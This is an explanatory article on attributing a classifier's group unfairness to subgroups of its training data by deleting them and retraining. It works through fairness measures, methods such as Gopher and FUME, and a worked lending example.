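# Attributing Model Unfairness to Training Subgroups by Deleting Them

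## What does deleting training data reveal about a model's unfairness?

A deletion audit traces a model's unequal treatment of two groups of people to its training data. The auditor removes a describable part of that data, retrains the model, and checks whether the difference between the groups has shrunk or grown. Most research on these audits concerns models that sort people into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks.

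Suppose a lender wants a program to decide which applicants get a loan. It has a table of past borrowers, where each row lists a person's features (age, savings, type of job, housing) and a label recording whether the loan turned out well. A learning algorithm uses these training rows to fit a classifier, a function that takes a new applicant's features and returns either a favourable decision (approval) or an unfavourable one (refusal). Before training, the lender sets aside some labelled cases, say 400 applicants, as the held-out set. The algorithm doesn't train on them, so the classifier's decisions on them are a reasonable guide to how it will treat new applicants.

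To look for unfairness, the lender divides the 400 by a trait such as sex, race or age into a protected group, whose treatment is in question, and a comparison group. The disparity is the difference between the two groups in some chosen rate, most simply the approval rate. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) gives an example in which a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, classifies German credit records. It was 10% more likely to classify people as good risks if they were 45 or older.

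Some of that gap is in the data before training. In the German data, 74% of the favoured age group have the favourable label, compared with 64% of the other group, so a classifier that reproduces these labels accurately will also show a gap. But these averages describe the data as a whole, so they don't identify which rows the classifier's gap depends on.

### The audit in four steps

A deletion audit estimates what the disparity between groups would be if the lender had never used a given set of training rows. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked the same counterfactual question about one row and one prediction: "what would happen if we did not have this training point".

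1. Choose a disparity. This means fixing the two groups, the rate and the held-out set, and measuring the gap that the original classifier produces.
2. Choose a training subgroup, the set of training rows to delete. Usually a rule picks it out, such as "aged 45 or over and female". The share of the training rows that it contains is its support.
3. Delete those rows and train again from the same recipe, with the same algorithm, features and settings. This is leave-subset-out retraining.
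4. Measure the disparity again on the same held-out set. The change is the subgroup's actual effect.

Deleting a subgroup removes its rows only from the training data. If the subgroup is women aged 45 or over, the 400 held-out applicants still include such women, and the new classifier is tested on all 400. Because both classifiers are tested on the same people, any change in the gap comes from a change in the classifier. The deletion may have caused that change, or it may come from randomness in training, which many procedures involve.

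A fall in the disparity after deletion suggests that the deleted rows contributed to it, and a rise suggests that they reduced it. Auditors usually measure a subgroup's contribution as the fall divided by the original disparity. The result depends on the training procedure as well as the data. The same rows might matter a good deal to a random forest and hardly at all to a logistic regression, because the two algorithms use them differently.

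The protected group determines which gap the auditor measures, while the training subgroup determines which rows are deleted from the training data. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the rule for deletion mentions sex or age. For example, Surve and Pradhan trained a random forest on census survey records of about 140,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, and measured the gap in favourable predictions between men and women. One of the subgroups they then deleted was part-time workers, who made up 14.31% of the training rows, and this reduced the gap by 14.21%.

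The rule "works part-time" doesn't mention sex, and part-time workers include men and women. One plausible explanation is that many part-time workers in the data are women with low incomes, so their rows strengthen the link between being a woman and the unfavourable label. The reported figures don't establish this, but across the five subgroups that Surve and Pradhan list for this data, deletion lowered the measured importance of sex as a feature in the forest by a modest 6% on average.

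### Feature rankings and error slices

An auditor might well start with one of two better-known kinds of tool that are also meant to explain a model's behavior.

One kind of explanation ranks the input features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of the case with some features blanked out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which also assigns every feature an importance value for a particular prediction.

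Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, give an example of what such rankings leave out. A classifier predicts that an unmarried 34-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. The developer runs LIME or SHAP and learns that her sex and her unmarried status mattered most. That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gives those features so much weight. The cause is in the census data, which record household income for married people and include more married men than married women, so being a married man is associated with high income in the data. Ranking one woman's features can't reveal this. Koh and Liang make the general point that methods like LIME explain a prediction in terms of a fixed model and do not explain where the model came from.

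*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes retraining a model without one feature and recomputing a fairness score. A deletion audit also retrains the model, but it deletes rows of the data instead of a column. With only a column removed, every person stays in the data, and the remaining columns may still carry information about group membership. The paper presents the result as an association and does not infer that the feature caused the disparity.

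Slice finding, the other kind of tool, starts from the model's errors. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which searches for "slices", subsets defined by a short rule on which a model does markedly worse than on the rest of the data. The slices are parts of the validation data, the labelled cases used to check a finished model, but they are easy to confuse with training subgroups because their rules look exactly the same. Surve and Pradhan describe the search as running over training data, whereas Chung and colleagues define it over validation data. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) speeds up the same sort of search with linear algebra, scoring slices by their size and errors.

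A model can have lower error for one group and still put that group at a disadvantage. Chung and colleagues measured a census income model by its log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities depart from the truth. The average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, so by this measure the model served women better. But in the version of the census data that Surve and Pradhan used, only 11% of women have the high-income label, against 31% of men. Predicting "low income" for a woman is usually correct, which probably accounts for much of the low loss, but it is also the unfavourable prediction. An auditor comparing rates of favourable predictions would therefore worry about the women, although a search for errors would lead to the men.

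Errors also add up across slices of the data, but the effects of deleting training rows need not. The sample had about 20,000 men and 10,000 women, so the overall loss of 0.35 is two thirds of the men's 0.41 plus one third of the women's 0.22. An analyst can calculate each slice's share of the total without training anything. Deleting two sets of training rows together need not change a disparity by the sum of their separate effects, because a model trained without one set may rely more on the other. Pradhan and colleagues give this as a reason why slice-finding methods do not carry over directly to fairness.

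### From regression diagnostics to fairness

Deleting data to measure its influence on a model long predates machine learning's interest in fairness. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed judging each data point in a regression by removing it, re-estimating the coefficients, and measuring how far they move. Cook also showed that this distance can be calculated from the full fit, without running a separate regression for every point. One example used employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The model fitted 1956 worst on the usual adjusted measure, but removing that year mattered little compared with removing 1951, which moved the estimates the most. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict. Slice finding would flag a case like 1956, which the model fits badly, while a deletion audit would flag one like 1951, which shapes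 the model.

Statisticians extended Cook's distance from single observations to sets. *Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance* (2012) shows that when one set of observations contains another, the larger set tends to have the larger distance. This complicates comparisons between subgroups of different sizes, though distances are comparable between sets of equal size. Statisticians also developed influence functions in the 1970s. These formulas predict how a fitted model changes when training rows are given less weight, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

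A year later, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) applied deletion to bias in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, which studied numerical representations of words that pick up gender stereotypes from text. They defined a document's share of the bias as the bias with the document minus the bias after removing it and retraining. Pradhan and colleagues applied the same subtraction to classifiers and rule-based subgroups in a system named Gopher, and Surve and Pradhan extended it to random forests with FUME. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes keeping all the rows but changing a small number of training labels to test whether the prediction for one particular person is unfair.

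### Why rules and not lists of rows

The counterfactual question applies to any set of rows, even an arbitrary list. An auditor could search for the few hundred borrowers who together account for most of the lender's disparity, but the result would be a list of row numbers. Pradhan and colleagues expect such raw lists to overwhelm the people who receive them. A rule describing a subgroup gives recipients something to check. Surve and Pradhan imagine a data scientist who sees the rule, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong earlier for the people in that subgroup, such as incorrect labels, and checks the records.

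Rules are also well suited to describing biased data. Pradhan and colleagues argue that sources of bias are seldom scattered at random through a table, and more often come from systematic faults in how people collected, selected or prepared the data. The household incomes in the census data are one example. They affect married people as a class, so a short rule that mentions marital status can describe the affected records.

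Deleting one borrower from many thousands will rarely change any of the 400 held-out decisions, and if no decision changes, the difference in approval rates stays the same. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) points out that removing rows one at a time can also miss the importance of a cluster of similar rows. Removing one has little effect because the similar rows remain, while removing all of them may change the model substantially. The paper adds that practical questions are often about groups anyway, such as one batch of an experiment or the examples that one crowdworker wrote.

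A rule joins conditions with "and", and each condition compares one column with a value. Chung and colleagues prefer short rules because people can read them. They divide numerical columns such as age into bands because a single age would pick out too few cases to matter. Pradhan and colleagues also use bands, partly to avoid near-duplicates like "under 40 hours a week" and "under 42 hours a week".

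Surve and Pradhan acknowledge that problematic rows are not guaranteed to gather in a part of the data that a rule can describe. A rule also covers sound records along with faulty ones, and it can refer only to columns in the table. If the lender's trouble began with one branch whose staff recorded repayments carelessly, and the table has no column for the branch, no rule will single those borrowers out. The auditor may partly succeed with a stand-in, such as the region where most of that branch's customers live, but will then delete many other people's records too.

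## Which measure of disparity should be explained?

Comparing approval rates can lead an auditor to different training rows than comparing errors, so the auditor has to choose a measure before deleting anything. Gopher and FUME together offer four measures. Each is a condition a fair classifier would meet, and the disparity is how far the classifier is from meeting it. In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant is actually creditworthy. S is 0 for the protected group and 1 for the comparison group. The vertical bar means "among".

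### Four measures and their denominators

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds if the classifier approves the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The denominator counts everyone in the group, creditworthy or not. Y does not appear in the formula, so an auditor can check statistical parity without knowing who repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on statistical parity.

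Equal opportunity holds if creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Each side is a true positive rate. Its denominator is the group's creditworthy members only, so decisions about everyone else have no effect on it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this measure as a relaxed version of a stricter one, equalized odds, which makes the same demand for people who are not creditworthy:

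Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds therefore compares both true positive rates and false positive rates, which have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of uncreditworthy people whom the classifier approves. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, averages the two gaps into a single number. This is convenient, but gaps with opposite signs can cancel in an average, so it is safer to look at both.

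Predictive parity starts from the decision and asks how often it was right:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 1)

Predictive parity compares positive predictive value across groups, and the denominator of that rate is the people whom the classifier approves. Retraining after a deletion can change who is in that denominator, as well as the numerator. The held-out set fixes the denominators of the other three measures, so retraining can change only their numerators.

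### The loan example

The lender's 400 held-out applicants include 160 people in the protected group and 240 in the comparison group.

| Held-out applicants | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 240 |
| Creditworthy | 80 | 144 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 56 | 126 |
| Not creditworthy | 80 | 96 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 8 | 18 |
| All approved | 64 | 144 |

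Dividing these counts by the right denominators gives the rates. Each gap is the comparison group's rate minus the protected group's.

| Rate | Measure that uses it | Protected group | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Statistical parity | 64/160 = 0.40 | 144/240 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 56/80 = 0.70 | 126/144 = 0.875 | 0.175 |
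| False positive rate | Equalized odds | 8/80 = 0.10 | 18/96 = 0.1875 | 0.0875 |
| Positive predictive value | Predictive parity | 56/64 = 0.875 | 126/144 = 0.875 | 0 |

The same classifier is unfair by three measures and fair by the fourth. The lender can correctly say that an approval means the same thing in both groups, since seven in eight approved applicants in each group are creditworthy. A creditworthy member of the protected group can correctly answer that the classifier rejects 30% of creditworthy people in her group and only 12.5% in the other. The false positive rates are based on only 8 and 18 people, so their error bars are wide.

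### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to look for a better classifier with all four gaps at zero. In general there isn't one, because the two groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that is creditworthy, here 50% in the protected group and 60% in the comparison group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in any group the base rate p ties the error rates (FPR and TPR) to the positive predictive value (PPV):

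FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The middle factor is the number of wrong approvals for each right one, which is 1/7 in both of the lender's groups. In the protected group p/(1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 1 × 1/7 × 0.70 = 0.10. In the comparison group p/(1 − p) is 1.5, so the false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/7 × 0.875 = 0.1875. If the lender lowers the comparison group's true positive rate to 0.70 while keeping the predictive values equal, that group's false positive rate falls to 1.5 × 1/7 × 0.70 = 0.15, which is still above 0.10. The last two factors are now equal across the groups, so the remaining gap comes only from the difference in base rates.

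Chouldechova worked this out in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, COMPAS could not satisfy predictive parity and also have equal false positive and false negative rates for both groups.

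Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. In each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true.

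Statistical parity is no easier to combine with the other measures. Hardt and colleagues object that it can rule out even a perfect classifier. A classifier that approved exactly the lender's creditworthy applicants would approve 50% of one group and 60% of the other, a gap of 0.10. Bargh and colleagues construct a case that satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds. Their invented bank has 8,000 mortgage applications, and 10% of younger applicants repay on time compared with 33% of more experienced ones. In both groups, the classifier preselects 30% of the applicants who repay and 30% of those who don't, so it is no better than drawing names at random.

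An identity that Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use in a proof shows how much of an approval gap the base rates produce. For the lender it gives:

0.20 = (0.6 × 0.175) + (0.4 × 0.0875) + (0.10 × 0.60)

The first two products come from the gaps in the true and false positive rates, and together they make 0.14. The third is the difference in base rates multiplied by 0.60, the amount by which the protected group's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. So if the classifier had the same true and false positive rates for the comparison group as for the protected group, an approval gap of 0.06 would remain. (Using the comparison group's rates for both groups gives 0.07.) The remaining gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier can't tell good risks from bad.

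A remainder of 0.06 may be tolerable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly satisfied incompatible measures at once. This is consistent with the theorems, because the remaining gaps shrink as the base rates get closer. An auditor who accepts small gaps can therefore often nearly satisfy several measures, but this is much harder when base rates are as far apart as 10% and 33%.

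Adding more measures doesn't settle which disparity to explain either. Smola and Smola prove that groups can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still differ on some further criterion, even when base rates are equal. But their theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, and an auditor concerned with one particular harm need not accept such a broad notion.

### The subgroups change with the measure

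Surve and Pradhan ran FUME on the German credit data under different measures, and it identified different subgroups for each. They conclude that no single subset accounts for the bias on every measure. The five subgroups they list for this dataset are for statistical parity only, and deleting any one of them removes about 90% or more of that disparity. Some of the variation between measures may be noise, since the dataset has just 1,000 rows, but some would be expected anyway because the measures have different denominators.

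Suppose that, after some deletion, the lender's classifier refuses nine of the 18 uncreditworthy comparison applicants it used to approve and decides every other case as before. The comparison group now has 135 approvals, so the approval gap falls from 0.20 to 0.1625. The false positive gap goes from 0.0875 to −0.006. The true positive gap stays at 0.175, because no creditworthy applicant's decision has changed. The predictive values, which were equal, are now 0.875 and 0.933. The deleted rows therefore accounted for a modest part of the approval gap, nearly all of the false positive gap and none of the true positive gap, and they had kept the predictive values equal.

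The original classifier satisfies predictive parity, so an auditor who chose that measure would have no disparity to explain, and computing a subgroup's contribution would require dividing by zero.

### Signed gap, absolute gap or ratio

After picking a rate, the auditor must decide how to compare the two groups' values. The signed gap subtracts one group's rate from the other's and is +0.20 for the lender's approval rates. The absolute gap drops the sign. The ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 0.40/0.60 = 0.67.

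The sign matters because retraining can reverse a disparity as well as reduce it. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compares the fairness of two models by subtracting one model's signed gap from the other's, because a disparity can change direction without changing size. A deletion audit also compares two models, the original classifier and the retrained one. If the retrained classifier approved 60% of the protected group and 40% of the comparison group, the absolute gap would be 0.20 both before and after, so the deletion would seem to have had no effect even though the signed gap had changed by 0.40.

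A deletion can reverse the gap and still shrink its absolute size. If the signed gap goes from 0.20 to −0.05, the absolute gap falls by three quarters, but the deletion has moved the signed gap by more than its original size and left the other group at a disadvantage. FUME uses absolute gaps and would count this as a reduction. Gopher uses signed gaps, and Pradhan and colleagues call a subgroup a root cause only if deleting it leaves the gap smaller and not below zero. A drawback of their rule is that it rejects deletions that overshoot parity only slightly.

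Deleting training data can overshoot and reverse the disparity. As a baseline for FUME, Surve and Pradhan deleted every training row in which a member of the protected group had the unfavourable label. On New York police stop-and-frisk records, this removed 44.8% of the rows and made the disparity eight times as large in the other direction. The absolute gap would show the increase but not the reversal.

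Even a signed gap can stay the same while many decisions change. Chouldechova and G'Sell compared COMPAS with a simple rule based on the number of prior offences. The two had about the same accuracy (66% and 64%) but gave different predictions for 32% of defendants. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large for COMPAS and close to zero for the simple rule.

A legal convention supports using ratios. Under the four-fifths rule from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the lender's 67% is below that threshold. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when rates are low. If a classifier approved 4% of one group and 6% of another, the difference would be only 0.02, but the ratio would be 0.67, the same as the lender's.

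A ratio can be an unstable audit target, though. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) points out that small shifts in the underlying rates can change it a lot. Raising the 4% rate by one percentage point increases the ratio from 0.67 to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the same rise takes the lender's ratio only from 0.67 to 0.68. Than accepts that ratios can overstate disparities when both rates are negligible, and so sets a minimum for the denominator. A ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. At 4% and 6% the approval ratio is 0.67, but the refusal rates are 96% and 94%, so their ratio is close to 1. The difference is two percentage points for either outcome.

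The signed gap is the better target for most deletion audits, with both groups' rates reported next to it. A gap can halve because the protected group's approval rate rises from 40% to 50%, or because the comparison group's rate drops from 60% to 50%. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), which argues for ratios, guards against the second case by also scoring how well the worse-off group does in absolute terms.

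### Gaps that a good model would also have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a fair model will often have different error rates across groups, although auditors who try to explain such a gap usually assume that a fair model would have none. They consider data that represent the population faithfully and the best possible model, one that assigns each person the true probability of the outcome given their features. This model will still usually perform differently across groups, because real disparities have given the groups different features or outcomes.

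A simplified lender shows how. Suppose that, in both groups, seven in eight applicants with strong savings repay and one in four with weak savings do. The groups differ only in that 40% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group have strong savings. The most accurate classifier approves only applicants with strong savings. For the protected and comparison groups respectively, its approval rates are 0.40 and 0.60, its true positive rates 0.70 and 0.84, and its false positive rates 0.10 and 0.20. Its predictive value is 0.875 for both. These figures are close to those in the loan example. Nothing is wrong with the classifier or its data, unless one counts the inequality in savings that the data accurately record.

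Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to study several ways in which groups can differ. They call the savings case covariate shift, meaning that the features differ between groups but the same features imply the same chance of the outcome. In other cases, the same features imply different chances, or the base rates differ but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in each group. In all of these cases, optimal prediction can still leave groups with unequal performance on some metric. It guarantees equal true and false positive rates only in the last case, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. If the model does use it, optimal prediction always gives sufficiency, meaning that a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in each group. Simulations with 50,000 training cases per setting generally agreed with the theory, so a shortage of data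 doesn't explain the disparities.

This is a problem for a deletion audit. The simplified lender's gap in true positive rates exists because the classifier learned from its training rows that savings predict repayment. Deleting enough of those rows may keep the classifier from learning this relationship, which would narrow the gap by making its predictions worse. An auditor who takes a zero gap as the standard could then blame good data for the gap.

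Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The evaluator picks a variable, reweights the whole population so that the variable is distributed as it is in one group, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. For the simplified lender, reweighting everyone so that 40% have strong savings gives a true positive rate of 0.70, the same as the protected group's rate, so savings account for the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues don't discuss deletion, but an auditor could use the gap that remains after reweighting as the disparity to explain, and look only for training rows that contribute to it.

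How much of the disparity the features leave unexplained varies between tasks. Pfohl and colleagues used census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and, separately, whether they had public health insurance. The features explained differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups better for income than for insurance, where they generally didn't explain them.

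A model can still be flawed when its controlled gap is zero. A lender that approved people by tossing a coin would give applicants with the same savings the same chance of approval, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't separate a poor fit from a real difference between groups in such cases. Choosing the control variable takes some knowledge of how the data came about, and it is also partly a moral choice, since controlling for savings means not holding the lender responsible for the difference in savings.

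The argument also assumes that the labels are right and the sample is representative, and both assumptions are doubtful for lending data. A table of past borrowers leaves out everyone the lender turned away. Pfohl and colleagues show that if inclusion in the data depends on the outcome together with the features or the group, a score that means the same thing for both groups in the data may not do so in the full population. Testing on held-out cases from the same table won't reveal the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) mentions a hiring example in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data to equalize base rates and seemed to reach parity on the usual measures. A disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

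The approval rate has an advantage when the labels are suspect, because it doesn't use them. *Access Denied* audits a recidivism model by statistical parity for this reason, citing the history of racial bias in police re-arrests. If the labels are reliable, the choice depends more on which kind of error does the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further checks, and false positive rates for a decision to detain someone.

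In the lender's case, the main harm is refusing people who would have repaid. If the lender trusts its repayment records, the natural gap to explain is the 0.175 difference in true positive rates, with a controlled version for comparison. If it doesn't, the approval gap of 0.20 is safer, but the auditor shouldn't expect better training data to remove all of it, because a classifier that made no mistakes by the lender's own records would still have an approval gap of 0.10.

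## How much of a disparity does one subgroup account for?

Suppose the lender settles on the approval gap of 0.20 and deletes a subgroup that makes up 5% of the training rows. After retraining, the classifier approves 72 of the 160 protected-group applicants, up from 64, and 138 of the 240 comparison applicants, down from 144. The approval rates are now 0.45 and 0.575, so the gap is 0.125. The subgroup's contribution is the fall in the gap divided by the original gap:

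(0.20 − 0.125) / 0.20 = 0.375

Deleting 5% of the rows removed a little over a third of the gap. The gap fell by 0.075, with 0.05 coming from extra approvals in the protected group and 0.025 from extra refusals in the comparison group.

### Two definitions with opposite signs

Let G(all) be the original signed gap and G(without S) the gap after deleting subgroup S and retraining. For Gopher, Pradhan and colleagues define three terms:

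- S is a *root cause* if 0 ≤ G(without S) < G(all).
- The *causal responsibility* of S is R = (G(all) − G(without S)) / G(all).
- The *interestingness* of S is U = R / support, where the support is the share of the training rows that S contains.

The lender's subgroup is a root cause because 0.125 lies between 0 and 0.20. Its responsibility equals its contribution, 0.375, and its interestingness is 0.375 / 0.05 = 7.5.

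Gopher's responsibility is "causal" only in the narrow sense that it compares two models. *GUDA* (2026), which traces generated images to groups of training images, defines its target similarly. It uses "counterfactual" to mean only the difference between models trained with and without a group, not a causal model of individual cases.

Surve and Pradhan use absolute gaps for FUME and subtract in the other order:

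φ = (|G(without S)| − |G(all)|) / |G(all)|

A subgroup that accounts for some of the disparity therefore has a negative φ, and the lender's subgroup has −0.375. But the paper's search rules use the opposite sign. Rule 5 keeps exploring a subgroup only if φ > 0, which by the definition would mean that deleting it made the disparity worse. The rule is meant to keep subgroups whose removal improves fairness, so a positive φ there evidently means a reduction in disparity. A program that used both the formula and the rule as printed would search among the wrong subgroups. From here on, a positive contribution means that deleting the subgroup reduced the disparity.

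The two definitions also differ in substance once a deletion reverses the gap.

| Lender's gap after deletion | Gopher's responsibility | FUME's φ as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.05 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| −0.20 | 2 | 0 |

Pradhan and colleagues state that responsibility is always below 1, but it equals 1 when the gap closes exactly and exceeds 1 when the gap reverses. Their root-cause condition excludes reversals, but their definition of the top-ranked subgroups selects the highest interestingness scores without repeating that condition. Read literally, the definition could rank first a deletion that completely reversed the lender's gap. The signed version is still easier to correct than FUME's, since any value above 1 means the deletion reversed the gap.

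### What dividing by support does

Suppose a second subgroup contains 20% of the training rows, and deleting it reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.08. Its contribution is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, compared with 0.375 for the smaller subgroup, but its interestingness score is lower, at 0.6 / 0.20 = 3. The larger subgroup therefore ranks first by contribution but second by score.

A score of 1 means that a subgroup's contribution equals its share of the rows. The smaller subgroup's score of 7.5 means that it contributes 7.5 percentage points for every 1% of the rows deleted. Pradhan and colleagues reason that if deleting either of two subgroups reduces the bias equally, the one that requires fewer changes to the data is more interesting. They also want deletions to do little damage to accuracy, but their score penalizes support instead of measuring accuracy.

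A subgroup's contribution can't exceed 1 unless deleting it reverses the gap, so its score can't exceed 1 divided by its support. Deleting the subgroup with 20% of the rows could remove the entire gap, and the subgroup would still score only 5, less than the 7.5 of a subgroup whose deletion removes about a third of the gap. That is a poor ranking if the fault in the data is widespread, for example if the lender recorded income wrongly for a fifth of its borrowers.

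Very small subgroups have the opposite advantage. If deleting 1% of the rows led the classifier to approve three more protected-group applicants, the gap would fall to 0.181. The contribution would be only 0.094, but the score would be 9.4, the best of the three, based on only three decisions. Setting a minimum support limits this problem. Pradhan and colleagues report that even with a minimum of 1%, deleting low-support subgroups didn't reduce bias by much, and subgroups with about 27% support dominated the top of the list. This may not hold in other data.

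An auditor can account for a subgroup's size without dividing by it. FUME ranks subgroups by contribution alone, but only within a range of support that the auditor sets, such as 5% to 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, cap the number of rows and look for the set within that limit whose deletion changes the model's output most. Both approaches compare subgroups of roughly similar size, so they don't need to assume that each 1% of the rows contributes the same amount of disparity. The lender could reasonably use the score to decide which subgroups to examine first, then list each one's contribution and support separately.

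### Small gaps and useless models

The contribution is the reduction in the gap divided by the original gap, so a trivial change can look important when the original gap is small. Suppose another lender's classifier approves 96 of 160 protected-group applicants and 147 of 240 comparison applicants, a gap of 0.0125. If deleting a subgroup leads it to approve two more protected-group applicants, the gap closes and the contribution is 1. The same two approvals would also lower the first lender's gap by 0.0125, from 0.20 to 0.1875, but the contribution would be only 0.0625. An auditor who compares several models, or several measures of disparity for one model, should therefore report the absolute change as well.

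Deletion can also close a gap by ruining the classifier. Pradhan and colleagues consider the extreme case of removing all the training data, which leaves a "perfectly unbiased classifier that makes random guesses" but, they add, explains nothing. This deletion has a contribution and a support of 1, so it scores 1 and ranks far below the lender's subgroups.

Whether random guessing counts as unbiased depends on the measure. It gives both groups the same approval rate and the same true positive rate. But the creditworthy share of approved applicants would match each group's base rate, about 50% in the protected group and 60% in the comparison group, which is a predictive parity gap of about 0.10. The lender's original classifier has no gap on that measure.

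Much smaller deletions can have a similar effect. If the lender deletes every borrower who failed to repay, the remaining labels are all favourable, so the retrained classifier will approve everybody. The approval gap is then zero, and the contribution is again 1. In the German credit data, unfavourable labels make up about 30% of the rows, so dividing the contribution by support would give this deletion a score of 3.3, slightly more than the lender's 20% subgroup. Comparing accuracy before and after the deletion reveals the problem, but dividing by support doesn't.

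### Less data or different data

Deleting a subgroup removes particular kinds of people from the training data and also leaves fewer rows. Having fewer rows can change the disparity by itself, because a classifier trained on less data may stop making fine distinctions between applicants, and may do so sooner for the smaller group.

The random-deletion control separates these effects. The auditor deletes as many randomly chosen rows as the subgroup contains, retrains with the same recipe and measures the gap on the same 400 applicants. Different draws remove different people, so the auditor repeats the procedure and looks at the whole range of results.

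If deleting a random 20% of the lender's rows usually leaves the gap near 0.20, the 20% subgroup's contribution of 0.6 comes from which rows it contains rather than its size. If random deletions usually brought the gap down to about 0.08, the subgroup would be no more responsible than a typical random fifth of the data. For results in between, the auditor can subtract the random deletions' average contribution from the subgroup's.

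Comparing a subgroup with random deletions matters most for small datasets. Koh and colleagues expect a model's parameters to stay close to their original values after a random deletion if the dataset is large, even when the deleted fraction is not negligible. This is less likely to hold for a dataset of 1,000 rows. To test their estimates, Surve and Pradhan deleted 1,000 random subsets of the German credit data and 1,000 subsets described by rules. For predictive parity and subsets containing 5% to 15% of the rows, they plot the contributions of both kinds on the same scale, from about 0.08 to 0.20. This suggests that random rows can account for a tenth or more of the disparity in these data, so a contribution of 0.15 from a rule would not be remarkable.

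The ordinary control doesn't show whether the rule itself matters, because a random deletion leaves the proportions of each group and label roughly unchanged, whereas deleting a subgroup usually shifts them. Suppose the lender's subgroup consists mainly of comparison-group borrowers with high savings who repaid. Deleting it lowers the comparison group's repayment rate in the training data, and deleting any other comparison-group borrowers who repaid would do the same. A stricter control would delete random rows with the same mix of groups and labels as the subgroup. If these deletions lowered the gap just as much, the condition about savings would add nothing to the explanation.

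### Why contributions don't add up

Suppose the lender's data contain two more subgroups, A and B, and the borrowers in A have almost the same features and labels as those in B. Deleting either subgroup alone lowers the gap from 0.20 to 0.19, a contribution of 0.05. Deleting both lowers the gap to 0.10, a contribution of 0.50. An auditor who deletes one subgroup at a time would rank both near the bottom of the list.

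The simplest case involves exact copies. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose a lender gives a new applicant the majority label of the five most similar past borrowers. If the eight most similar borrowers are identical, the lender can delete any three of them without changing the decision. If it deletes all eight, the label depends on other borrowers.

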